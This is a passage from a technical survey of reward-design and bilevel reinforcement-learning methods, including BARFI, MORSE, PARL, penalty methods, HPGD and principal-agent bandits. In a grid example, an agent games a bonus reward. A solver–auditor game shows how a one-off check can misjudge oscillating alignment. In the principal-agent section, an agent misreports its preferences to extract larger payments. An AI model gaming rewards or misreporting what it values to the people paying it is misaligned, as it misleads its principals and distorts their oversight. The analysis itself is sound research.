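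In 2018 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh introduced LIRPG, which stands for learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient. It adds a learned bonus to the task's own reward. The agent takes one policy-gradient step on the total, and LIRPG then changes the bonus in the direction that would have made that step more valuable under the task's reward alone. This is the unrolled formula with T = 1:

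dΦ₁/dr = η(dW/dθ₁) · A₀.

The method needs no matrix inverse and stores almost nothing, so it can run alongside ordinary training. However, its gradient captures only how the reward affects the learner's next update, so it misses longer-term effects on learning.

BiPaRS (2020), from Yujing Hu and colleagues, starts with a bonus the designer has already written and learns how much weight to give it in different situations. The weight can fall to zero or become negative where the bonus is harmful. Learning these weights is an easier outer problem than inventing a bonus from scratch, and it lets the designer pass on partial knowledge of the task.

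Gupta and colleagues point out that most of these methods account for only the next update or the next few, which limits how well they can predict the final policy. Their own method, BARFI, also weights the designer's hints but computes the gradient with the implicit formula.

### BARFI and misleading hints

BARFI learns a reward with three parts:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × designer's hint.

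The outer search adjusts the weights φ to raise the task reward, which serves as the designer's value. Many settings of φ, including one that leaves out the hint entirely, can lead to equally good final behaviour. To choose among them, BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor and penalises high values of it. An agent with a low discount factor hardly looks ahead, so it can do well only if the reward shows immediately which actions are good.

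Gupta and colleagues tested whether BARFI could distinguish good hints from bad ones. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. The good hint gave a reward of 5 for matching the action of a well-tuned controller and −1 otherwise, and the misleading hint reversed the signs. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One hint rewarded pushing in the direction of motion, which is the right strategy, and another rewarded speed alone.

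| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added directly | Hint used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, misleading | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, good | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, speed only | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases, but a designer who knew that the hint was good would have done slightly better in CartPole by simply adding it.

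The telescoping sum explains the two strange CartPole results for potential-based shaping. The CartPole hints depend on the action, so the shaping guarantee doesn't cover them, and the sum leaves behind −h(s, a) instead of −h(s). The learner then loses 5 for following good advice and gains 1 for ignoring it, while the misleading hint pushes it towards the right action.

The speed hint in MountainCar is a proper potential because it depends only on the state, yet it scored zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that a proper potential leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates noisier. An agent that rarely reaches the top of the hill therefore gets no extra guidance. The unchanged average also makes A zero for such a potential, so a hypergradient through plain policy-gradient training gives the search no signal for adjusting it.

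In a small grid, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and an extra reward of 50 for each visit to the centre. An ordinary learner kept circling the centre and never reached the goal. BARFI learned a negative weight for the centre, and the agent went to the goal. In another version, the extra reward was misleading near the start and helpful near the goal, and BARFI learned to cancel it only near the start.

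The last test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty for effort four times larger, ordinary training made no progress, while BARFI and its unrolled version both learned to run. The policy was a neural network, which shows that the gradient calculation works beyond tiny problems. But the learned reward had only two adjustable numbers, so trying a grid of values might have worked too. The experiments used 15 to 16 years of processor time in total, a lot for tasks of this size.

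BARFI can in principle also compensate for flaws in the learning rule. The most common policy-gradient update omits a discount factor, so it is not the gradient of any function and can settle on an inferior policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that there is a reward that makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. But the reward in their proof depends on the agent's current policy, so the search would have to keep revising it throughout training.

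### MORSE: leaving poor local optima

A gradient shows the best direction from the current reward, but not whether there is a better reward elsewhere. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, found that this was a serious problem for BARFI's approach on robotics tasks with several goals. They trained policies for a two-legged walking robot under about 100 random weightings of three rewards and plotted the results, which formed a surface with many separate peaks.

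They first demonstrated the problem in a harder version of CartPole, where the agent had to move the cart to the right while balancing the pole, and one of the rewards worked against balancing. The best weights from a grid search succeeded about 50% of the time. Following the gradient from random weights succeeded 30% of the time, and replacing the weights at random after every five gradient updates raised this to 50%. Ten runs per method is weak evidence, but the results suggested that the search needed restarts.

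Their method, MORSE (multi-objective reward shaping with exploration), restarts more selectively:

1. The policy trains under the current weights, and the implicit gradient adjusts the weights at intervals.
2. At longer intervals, MORSE checks whether performance has stopped improving. If it has, MORSE restarts with a probability equal to the current failure rate, so a policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a 20% chance of a restart.
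3. To restart, MORSE draws several random sets of weights and favours those least like the ones it has tried.
4. It resets the policy as well, so that habits learned under the old reward do not stop the agent exploring.

MORSE judges novelty by training one network to copy the output of a fixed random network on the weights MORSE has already tried. The copy is poor for unfamiliar weights, so a large error indicates a new region.

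Xie and colleagues tested the restarts on 30 artificial functions, which take far less time to evaluate than robots take to train. Each search had 100 steps to find the maximum, and the best possible score was 1.

| Method | Sparse spikes | Smooth polynomial | Random network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
| Restart at fixed intervals | 0.102 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.496 |
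| MORSE | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 |
| MORSE with random restarts | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 |

Restarting on a fixed schedule was worse than never restarting, because it threw away good solutions. Most of MORSE's advantage came from restarting only when performance was poor. Choosing new weights by novelty raised the average only from 0.840 to 0.873, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so the evidence for this part of the method is much weaker.

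On eight simulated robotics tasks, including a four-legged robot with nine rewards and an arm lifting a cube, MORSE did better than a gradient-only search and came close to weights tuned by experts. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of weights on three of the tasks to include negative values, the gradient-only search got much worse while MORSE hardly changed. A version that relied on restarts without the gradient also did worse than MORSE, so the gradient was useful once the search had found a promising region.

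The comparison with experts is limited because Xie and colleagues set the success criteria by observing policies trained on the experts' weights. For the MuJoCo tasks, they chose criteria that the experts' policy met over 90% of the time. MORSE therefore recovered behaviour that was already known to be good, and the experiment left little room for it to find anything better.

A reward found with a warm start may not work when a policy is trained from scratch. To test this, Xie and colleagues ran MORSE eight times for a flying quadcopter, fixed the resulting rewards and used them to train new policies while randomly varying the quadcopter's mass and starting position. These rewards performed about as well as the experts' reward.

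Xie and colleagues also compared the implicit gradient with the meta-gradient approach from BiPaRS, without restarts. The two performed similarly, and they suspect that both got stuck in local optima. On these tasks, the starting weights seem to have mattered more than the choice of gradient estimate. Researchers now use BARFI and BiPaRS mainly as components and baselines, and MORSE uses their gradients more reliably when the reward has many conflicting parts.

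This approach still needs careful timing. Xie and colleagues advise waiting for the policy to settle before changing the reward, changing the weights slowly, and skipping an update if the Neumann series diverges. If restarts come too early, the search rejects good weights before the policy has learned to use them. Each run took under an hour and a half on one graphics processor, but the researchers warn that rewards with very many entries remain difficult.

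### Rewards for the learner's next update

Where these methods use short-term changes in the learner, they do so to estimate a longer-term result. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) instead optimises the reward's effect on the learner's next update. It calls a reward informative if the learner performs well after one update on it, so the best reward depends on what the learner can already do.

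Calculating this directly would mean updating the learner under every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues use the one-step gradient to derive a simpler criterion:

I(R) = E[ w(s, a) · (B(s, a) − B̄(s)) · (R(s, a) − R̄(s)) ].

B(s, a) is how good action a is in state s, according to a policy that already performs the task well. The bars denote averages over the learner's current choices, and the weight w is larger for states that the good policy visits often and for actions that the learner already takes often. A reward function scores highly if it gives above-average rewards to better-than-average actions where the learner can make use of those rewards.

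A criterion based on one update would normally have short-horizon bias. Devidze and colleagues guard against this by allowing only rewards under which the good policy remains optimal. They can also require a reward to have a simple form, such as one value for a whole block of squares, so that people can understand it.

They tested the method in a grid of four rooms and in a corridor where the agent had to collect a key before reaching the goal. Agents learned faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward or an earlier design that ignored the learner's progress. The advantage was larger for a group of learners with different bad habits, such as often choosing the wrong action at doorways. For an idealised learner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, they proved that the number of rounds needed grows only with the number of actions, not the number of states.

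The method requires a good policy in advance, so it suits teaching a known skill better than discovering how to do a new task. The criterion is also linear in the reward, so doubling a useful difference in reward doubles its score. The limits on the allowed rewards therefore determine how extreme the chosen reward becomes. In the four-room grid, the method quickly assigned rewards of large magnitude.

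Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and that continually changing rewards could make learning unstable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

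## When does the search converge, and to what?

Every method described so far alternates between changing the reward and letting the learners respond. This process is not guaranteed to converge to a good reward. The learners may never settle, even under a fixed reward. If they do settle each time, the outer search may still keep changing the reward. Even if both settle, the final reward may serve the designer badly.

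The last of these failures can occur in the three-task example. Suppose the learner always takes the option with the higher total. The designer starts with a penalty of 1 and follows the gradient, but Φ is flat at that penalty, so the penalty never changes. The learner and the search have both converged, but the designer gets 0.200 when 0.367 is available.

### What the usual assumptions prevent

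Convergence proofs for gradient methods usually assume that each reward has exactly one best response. If several responses tie, the gradient may not exist. At a penalty of 8/7, for example, the learner does equally well by answering the hard task or abstaining. The slope of the learner's value with respect to the penalty is −0.7 if the designer assumes it answers and 0 if the designer assumes it abstains.

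An entropy term with weight λ removes such ties. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, prove that, under mild conditions, the best policy then changes by at most a constant times the change in reward, divided by λ. For a choice between two options, the probability of choosing one rises by at most 1/(4λ) per unit increase in its reward. This bound is 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 25 at λ = 0.01.

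The proofs also assume that Φ is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most some number L per unit of reward. This limits how large a step the designer can safely take. If each step is β times the slope, then near a peak with curvature L it multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − βL. A step with βL = 0.5 halves the distance, but one with βL = 2.5 lands on the other side of the peak, 1.5 times as far away, so the search diverges. In the three-task example, the maximum curvature contributed by each task grows as 1/λ², so lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 could require steps 25 times smaller.

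Two timescales address a different problem, which is that the designer may react to behaviour that is already out of date. Suppose one number θ describes the learner's behaviour, training pulls θ towards r, and the designer wants θ = 1. Both update together:

θ ← θ + 0.1(r − θ)

r ← r + b(1 − θ)

The learner would settle under any fixed r, and the designer always pushes in the direction that the current behaviour seems to call for. Whether the pair settles depends on b:

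| Designer's step size b | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | θ approaches 1 without overshooting |
| 0.5 | θ overshoots and oscillates, but settles |
| 1 | The oscillation never dies out |
| 1.5 | The oscillation grows by about 2.5% per round |

When b is large, r is already far past 1 by the time θ reaches it. In a two-timescale scheme, the designer's steps become ever smaller relative to the learner's, so the reward is nearly constant while the learner adapts, and the learner has nearly finished adapting when the designer updates the reward. Mingyi Hong and colleagues published convergence rates for such a scheme in 2023, for inner problems with a single well-defined optimum.

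Changing the reward slowly keeps the designer from acting on the learner's old behaviour, but it slows the outer search. Most of the methods below instead retrain the learner almost to its best response after each change of reward. This also keeps the designer from acting on old behaviour, but it takes more inner training per step.

### What a convergence rate measures

Φ can have many peaks, so these methods aren't guaranteed to find the highest one. Most of their guarantees concern stationary points, where the hypergradient is zero. A typical theorem gives the number of reward changes after which the average squared length of the hypergradient falls below a tolerance ε. A rate of ε⁻¹ means that a tolerance ten times smaller takes about ten times as many changes, and a rate of ε⁻² means about a hundred times as many.

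A small gradient doesn't always mean that the search has found a good reward. In the three-task example with λ = 0.1, the slope at a penalty of 0 is only 0.0004. If ε is one in a million, the square of that slope is already below ε, so a search that started there would meet the standard immediately. The induced value there would be 0.200, compared with 0.365 at the best penalty for that learner. The guarantees are still useful for ruling out endless drift and for comparing how much computation different methods need, but a designer who wants a good reward also needs restarts, a good starting point or a separate reason to think that Φ has only one peak.

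### PARL: when the designer's data depend on the learner

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an agent's behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, point out that the usual procedure treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset when it fits the reward. But the agent produced the behaviours being compared, so a different reward would lead to a different agent and give people different behaviours to judge.

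In PARL, the designer's outer objective is an average over behaviour drawn from the policy that the current reward produces. Its gradient therefore includes a term for how changing the reward shifts that behaviour. The algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps and applies the implicit formula before each reward update.

The theorem gives a rate of ε⁻¹ to a stationary point, but under strong assumptions. The learner must have one optimum and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which some fixed μ > 0 satisfies

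gap to the best value ≤ (length of gradient)²/(2μ)

everywhere. This rules out places where the learner is doing badly but its gradient is almost zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning has such places. Take a learner that chooses between answering and abstaining, where abstaining is better by 1, and let it follow the plain policy gradient on its log-odds of answering. At log-odds of 10 it almost always answers, so it is nearly 1 short of the best value, but its gradient is only 0.000045. The condition would need a μ of about one in a billion, and higher log-odds would need an even smaller one.

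Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the matrix H, the second derivative of the learner's objective, never has an eigenvalue near zero. In the same example, H is zero when the learner answers half the time, so the implicit formula fails there because it requires inverting H. Their proof further assumes that all the derivatives are known exactly, but in practice the designer can only estimate them from samples.

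The experiments with A-PARL used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program replaced the human judges, comparing behaviours by their true reward with some human-like mistakes added. A-PARL performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. It had learned to open the door after half a million steps, when the earlier method PEBBLE was still stuck. These results support including the missing term, but they don't test the theorem, because its conditions are hard to check for continuous robot control.

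### The penalty method

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the learner's response by turning the two levels into one. Let V_r(θ) be the agent reward that a policy with weights θ earns under r. The designer then solves

maximise W(θ) − ρ[max V_r − V_r(θ)] over both r and θ.

The bracket is the amount by which θ falls short of the best policy under r. If the penalty weight ρ is large, the solution can't rely on behaviour that the learner could improve on substantially under r.

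If ρ is too small, the method assumes a cooperative learner. With the original three-task learner and c = 1, answering the hard task instead of abstaining gains the learner 0.1 and leaves the designer 0.5 worse off. With ρ = 2, assuming that the learner abstains adds a penalty of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 but avoids the designer's loss of 0.5, so the method assumes abstention, although the learner actually answers. Correcting this requires ρ > 5. As c approaches 8/7, the learner's gain shrinks towards zero and the required ρ grows without limit.

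In general, if W lies between −C/2 and C/2, keeping the shortfall below about δ requires a ρ of C/δ. For example, if W lies between −1 and 1, a shortfall of 0.01 requires a ρ of 200. A second version, the Bellman penalty, scores the policy's choice in each state assuming that all later choices are optimal. Its ρ needs to grow only as 1/√δ, where δ is the shortfall measured on the Bellman penalty's own scale.

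The algorithm needs no second derivatives. To find how the first penalty changes with the reward, it compares what the current policy does with what a nearly optimal policy for r would do. But it must train that nearly optimal policy at every outer step. It must also take smaller steps as ρ grows, so it needs about ρε⁻¹ steps. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, note that ρ must be at least of order ε^(−0.5), which brings the total to at least order ε^(−1.5). The algorithm ends at a stationary point of the penalised problem, which may not be a local optimum. If it is one, it is also a local optimum of the original problem with a small shortfall allowed.

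Shen and colleagues first tested the method on ten random games with 100 states, in which a leader and a follower each had five actions. The follower ended close to its best response, and the leader earned more than when both players followed their own gradients. With simulated human feedback on Atari games, the method beat the standard approach on two of three games and roughly matched its final score on the third, with steadier training.

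The method also extends to two inner learners with exactly opposed rewards. The penalty is then the sum of what each learner could gain by changing its policy while the other's stays fixed, which is zero only at an equilibrium. In five small random environments where the designer could add a bonus of up to 0.2 to the learners' payoffs, this version led to equilibria that the designer valued more than those found by an earlier gradient method.

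### One reward for many learners

Thoma and colleagues designed their algorithm, HPGD, for leaders, such as tax authorities, that face many different followers and can't see how each one makes its decisions. At each step the algorithm draws a random follower or situation, samples the follower's behaviour, estimates the hypergradient from those samples and updates the reward. Followers can use any learning method, provided that their policies end up on average within δ of the best response.

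After N steps of size α, the expected squared hypergradient is at most of order

1/(αN) + δ + α.

The 1/(αN) term is the progress still to be made, δ is the bias from imperfect followers, and α reflects the noise in the estimates. If α and δ both shrink as 1/√N, so does the whole bound, which gives a rate of ε⁻². If the followers' error stays fixed, the bound never falls below that error, however long the search runs. Thoma and colleagues note that 1/√N matches the best possible rate for noisy searches over smooth functions with many peaks.

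Training the followers accurately can take most of the computation. With soft Q-learning, an entropy-regularised form of Q-learning, reducing the squared error to 2^(−k) takes on the order of k·2^k updates. If the designer controls the followers' training, the algorithm can reduce this to about k² updates by usually stopping training early, occasionally training for longer, and giving the rare long runs extra weight so that the average estimate is unchanged. For k = 10, that is 100 updates instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants. However, this makes the estimates noisier by a factor of about k.

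In a test with four connected rooms, the follower had one of two goals, and the designer could add penalties to squares to steer it through a marked cell. The penalties also counted against the designer's objective. One goal needed only slight steering, but the other required blocking the shortest route, so using few penalties was a local optimum. In one setting, HPGD escaped that optimum after about 5,000 steps and scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a method with exact gradients and 0.59 for a method that used only scores.

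Thoma and colleagues suggest that the noise in HPGD's estimates helped it escape a poor stationary point, and they say they chose this setting to demonstrate the effect. Of the nine settings they tried, HPGD was clearly ahead in two, and the exact-gradient method beat it in five. Noise can help a search in this way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and these results give little reason to count on it.

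### Dropping the convexity assumption

Yang and colleagues show that an entropy-regularised learner has a well-defined hypergradient even though its training problem isn't convex. The learner's optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Because the discount factor γ is below 1, the equation that defines these values has exactly one solution, and that solution changes smoothly with the reward.

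The derivative of the learner's value with respect to the reward for entering a square is the learner's expected discounted number of visits to that square. With γ = 0.9 and visits at steps 1 and 3, each extra unit of reward adds 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629 to the learner's value. The designer can estimate the derivative by watching the policy act, without inverting a large matrix of second derivatives.

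When the designer knows how the environment works, the search converges at a rate of ε⁻¹, and the learner needs only a constant number of updates after each change of reward because it starts from what it has already learned (a warm start). In a warm-started bandit search, earlier rewards could distort the scores. Here, the learner can converge to only one solution for each reward, so its history affects how quickly it converges but doesn't change the solution.

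Without a model of the environment, the search still needs on the order of ε⁻¹ changes of reward if the designer can compute averages exactly, but each change requires more inner training than it does with a model. If the designer must estimate the averages from samples, the search needs about ε^(−1.5) changes of reward and ε^(−3.5) samples. All of these results assume finite numbers of states and actions.

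The experiments went beyond that setting. They used simulated preferences on three Atari games and three robot-control tasks. The method, SoBiRL, had a higher average score than the penalty method on all six tasks and a higher one than HPGD on five, but the margins were often small compared with the variation between the five runs. An agent trained on the true reward outscored SoBiRL on five of the six tasks, by a wide margin on a two-legged walking task (4,553 against 2,996).

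SoBiRL's outer objective was to predict the simulated judge's preferences, but on the game BeamRider its reward model predicted only about 54% of them correctly. The standard method's reward model predicted about 85% correctly, yet its agent scored lower than SoBiRL's. Yang and colleagues argue that their hypergradient gives up some accuracy to explore rewards that produce better policies. If so, SoBiRL's good scores don't come from doing well on the objective that the convergence theorem covers.

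### The sample bound of July 2026

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends this approach to continuous states and actions, where a neural network usually can't represent the exp(Q/λ) policy exactly. Its algorithm estimates the derivative of the learner's value with a method like Q-learning, but with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The resulting hypergradient is approximate, and its error disappears only if the network can represent the ideal policy.

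The algorithm needs about ε⁻² samples, whereas the best earlier method for continuous problems needed about ε⁻³. The earlier method approximated the outer gradient with a setting σ, and a small σ reduced the bias but amplified the sampling noise. The new algorithm avoids this trade-off by using the form of the best policy. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound gives 10,000 samples, compared with a million for the earlier one and ten million for Yang and colleagues' sampled method.

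Saxena and colleagues also drop earlier work's assumptions that the designer's objective satisfies the PL condition and that the learner has only one optimal set of weights. Their analysis still assumes that the learner tracks one of these optimal solutions as the reward changes. A network that jumped from one solution to another would violate that assumption.

The table gives all the rates in terms of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

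| Method | Main assumptions about the learner | Changes of reward | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | One optimum, PL condition, H never near zero, exact derivatives | ε⁻¹ | not given |
| Penalty method (Shen and colleagues) | Regularised, finite states and actions | ρε⁻¹ | not given |
| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Entropy-regularised, finite, close to its best response | ε⁻² | not given |
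| SoBiRL, exact averages (Yang and colleagues) | Entropy-regularised, finite | ε⁻¹ | not given |
| SoBiRL, sampled (Yang and colleagues) | The same | ε^(−1.5) | ε^(−3.5) |
| July 2026 method (Saxena and colleagues) | Entropy-regularised, policy close to the ideal form | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻² |

### Learners that circle each other

These guarantees, except the one for the penalty method's extension to opposed learners, assume that each learner faces a fixed problem once the designer has set the reward. This assumption fails for the solver and the auditor because each one's best behaviour depends on the other's.

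With the starting rewards from that game, the solver's margin is 2p_audit − 0.5 and the auditor's is 0.9 − 1.5p_align. If each agent's log-odds change continuously in proportion to its margin, starting at 60% alignment and 50% checking, alignment swings between 31% and 85% and checking between 8% and 50%. The pair returns exactly to where it started, so the cycle repeats forever. If both agents instead take steps of finite size at the same time, the cycles widen.

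Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that a large family of learning rules never settles in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions. Play keeps returning close to its starting point. The solver–auditor game isn't zero-sum, but multiplying the auditor's rewards by 4/3 makes the two margins exact opposites, so the result applies.

Averaged over a full cycle, alignment and checking occur at their equilibrium rates of 60% and 25%, and the designer's value equals its equilibrium value of 0.155. Within the cycle, however, the designer's value is −0.22 when alignment is lowest and 0.47 when alignment is highest. A search that scores the pair once after each block of training could therefore rank the same profile very high or very low, depending on when the block ends. The designer could fix this by averaging the scores over a whole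 cycle, but would need to know how long a cycle lasts.

An entropy term damps the learners' movement. With λ = 0.5, the same pair spirals inwards and settles at the rates calculated earlier, 68% alignment and 44% checking, so the induced value is well defined again, although for slightly different learners. The penalty method's proof for two learners doesn't automatically cover this case, because it needs their rewards to stay exactly opposed as the designer changes them. They would not stay opposed if the designer rewarded the solver and the auditor separately.

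### Designing while the learners play

Waiting for several learners to reach equilibrium after every change of reward takes a lot of computation. In 2022 Boyi Liu, Jiayang Li and colleagues proved that the designer and the players can instead each take one step at a time. The designer keeps a running estimate of how the equilibrium changes with the reward, so it doesn't optimise only for the players' next move.

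Their guarantee covers convergence to the best incentives, not just to a stationary point, but it needs strong conditions. The game must pull players back towards a single equilibrium from wherever they are, and the designer's induced objective must have a single well-curved optimum. Without entropy, the solver–auditor game fails the first condition because the players circle the equilibrium.

Chinmay Maheshwari and colleagues propose another method for designers who want the best total outcome for all the players. It charges each player for its externality, the harm that a little more of its activity does to everyone else. If one more car on a road delays other drivers by two minutes in total, the toll should equal the value of those two minutes. The designer updates the charges slowly while the players learn, without needing to know how they learn. Any point where the charges stop changing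 gives the socially best outcome, but whether the process reaches such a point depends on further conditions, including that the players would settle if the charges were fixed. The designer also needs to know the marginal harm, which is easier to measure for traffic on a road than for a misleading answer.

### When past choices change the scores

Bandit methods avoid the smoothness assumptions. However, regret is a poor measure of a warm-started search, because the score a profile would get in round 50 depends on which profiles the picker chose in the first 49 rounds.

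For example, suppose profile A scores 0.1 until the designer has held it for five consecutive rounds and 0.5 after that, and any interruption resets the count. Profile B always scores 0.2. A picker that tries A in ten non-consecutive rounds gets 0.1 each time, so it settles on B. Over 100 rounds, it collects 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.2 = 19.

Ordinary regret keeps the actual history and changes only the current choice. With this history, A would have scored 0.1 in every round, so B appears to be the best fixed profile, with a total of 20. The regret is then only 1, or 0.01 per round. But holding A from the beginning would have scored 5 × 0.1 + 95 × 0.5 = 48.

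Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced policy regret in 2012 to measure this loss. It compares the picker with a designer who had made the same choice in every earlier round too. Let f_k be the score in round k, which may depend on all the choices so far. Then

policy regret = max over r of [f₁(r) + f₂(r, r) + … + f_K(r, …, r)] − [f₁(r₁) + f₂(r₁, r₂) + … + f_K(r₁, …, r_K)].

In the example this is 48 − 19 = 29.

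Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit method can guarantee low policy regret if the scores may depend on the whole history. A single early choice might do permanent damage, and the picker can't know this in advance. For example, a learner might never attempt a question again after a harsh penalty.

If the scores depend only on a limited number of recent choices, the picker can hold each choice for a block of rounds and treat the block as one trial. With blocks of about K^(1/3) rounds, a method like EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows as K^(1/2), has policy regret that grows as K^(2/3). For 1,000 rounds, this gives blocks of ten, over which A averages (5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 0.30, so the picker can discover that A beats B. In blocks of six, A would average only 0.167 and lose to B, even though its score reaches 0.5 in the last round.

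Starting every trial from the same weights removes the influence of earlier profiles, so the two kinds of regret agree. Trials still need to be long, because a fresh learner that trains under A for only five rounds never reaches the higher score.

Rising bandits suit learners that keep their progress. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues (2022) studied options whose expected scores never fall with use and rise by smaller and smaller amounts. ORSO comes close to this setting because each candidate reward's policy trains only when the picker selects that reward. Because the gains shrink, the picker can calculate an upper bound on an option's future score. If its scores so far are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.17, the last gain was 0.03, so ten more rounds can bring it to at most 0.17 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.47. An option with a low score but a high upper bound is worth more trials.

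That reasoning fails for profile A even if A keeps its progress. Its score doesn't rise for five rounds, so the ceiling would be 0.1, and then it jumps by 0.4. Some learning curves do have a long flat start. For example, the fishing agent in Sorg's thesis needed about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish. If a designer suspects such a curve, the only remedy is to hold some unpromising profiles for much longer than their early scores seem to justify.

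## What changes when the learners have goals of their own?

So far the designer has been able to set an agent's whole reward. Some agents come with goals that the designer can't rewrite, such as a customer, a contractor or a trained system that belongs to another company. The designer can only add something to what the agent already wants, and the addition usually costs money. If r₀ is the agent's own reward and x is the set of payments, the problem becomes

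maximise W(θ*(r₀ + x)) − w·C(x) over all x ≥ 0,

where C(x) is the cost of the payments and w is how much the designer minds that cost. Another version drops the cost term and sets a budget, C(x) ≤ B. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the designer as the principal.

The cost changes which incentive is best. In the three-task example, suppose the learner's own reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for an abstention, with the same pull of 0.6 towards answering. The designer's only incentive is a payment of x for each abstention. The learner then abstains on a task when x exceeds 2p − 0.5, where p is its chance of answering correctly. This threshold is 0.1 for the hard task and 0.7 for the middle one.

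| Payment per abstention | Tasks the learner answers | Designer's value before payments | After payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all three | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| just over 0.1 | easy and middle | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | easy and middle | 0.367 | 0.233 |

The best payment, like the penalty discussed under ties, only just reaches the threshold, so a designer who slightly underestimates the threshold loses the whole effect.

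The best reward to offer is sometimes zero, because a change in behaviour is worth inducing only if the designer gains more from it than the learner gives up. If the pull were 1.2, for example, the learner would need a reward of 0.7 to abstain on the hard task, but the designer would gain only 0.5.

### Finding the smallest sufficient payment

In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) study a designer who doesn't know what the agent wants. In each round, the designer offers a payment for one action. The agent knows its value s_a, between 0 and 1, for each action a, and takes the action with the highest value plus payment. The designer sees the agent's action and receives a noisy reward with mean θ_a for action a.

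To get action a, the designer has to make up the difference between that action and the agent's favourite:

π*_a = (highest s) − s_a.

The designer's net value is therefore θ_a + s_a − (highest s). The last term is the same for every action, so the best action to buy is the one with the highest combined value to the designer and the agent. Scheid and colleagues tested their method on a simulated game with these values:

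| Action | Agent's value | Designer's value | Smallest payment | Designer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The IPA method uses binary search to find the smallest payment the agent will accept for each action. For action 3, it first offers 0.5, and the agent accepts, so the smallest payment is at most 0.5. It then offers 0.25, which the agent refuses because 0.73 + 0.25 = 0.98 is less than the 0.99 from action 2. It next offers 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and about 0.266, and the agent accepts each one. After these six offers, the designer knows the smallest payment is between 0.25 and about 0.266.

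In a game of 10,000 rounds, IPA makes 14 such offers per action, or 70 in total. It then adds a tiny margin to avoid ties, and overpays by at most 0.0002. An ordinary bandit method plays the remaining rounds, using the reward minus the payment as its score. Averaged over 100 runs, IPA's regret was nearly as low as that of a bandit method that knew the smallest payments from the start.

The search is efficient because the agent's preferences never change, so each refusal rules out all lower payments. The search also relies on the agent responding honestly. Suppose the agent acts as if action 4 were its favourite and it needed 0.81 to switch to action 3. The designer then gets only 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 from action 3, the same as from action 4 without a payment. If the designer pays, the agent gets 0.73 + 0.81 = 1.54 instead of 0.99.

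Scheid and colleagues point out that an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to bargain in this way. An agent that plans ahead might, and *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies how a designer can learn good incentives for such an agent when the agent also has private information.

### Agents that are still learning

An agent may not yet know how much each action is worth to it. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Estimating and Incentivizing Imperfect-Knowledge Agents with Hidden Rewards*, give the example of an electricity utility that pays another company for storage capacity while both are still learning what each contract is worth to them. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, model an agent that keeps a running average of what each action has earned it, adds the payment offered for that action, and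 chooses the action with the highest total.

Binary search can fail with this agent. Suppose its favourite action has averaged 0.60 over four tries and the action the designer wants has averaged 0.40, so the smallest sufficient payment is 0.20. The designer has narrowed the range to between 0.125 and 0.25, and offers 0.1875. The agent refuses, takes its favourite action and happens to earn 1. That action's average rises to (4 × 0.60 + 1)/5 = 0.68, which raises the smallest sufficient payment to 0.28. The search can't find this payment because it has already ruled out everything above 0.25.

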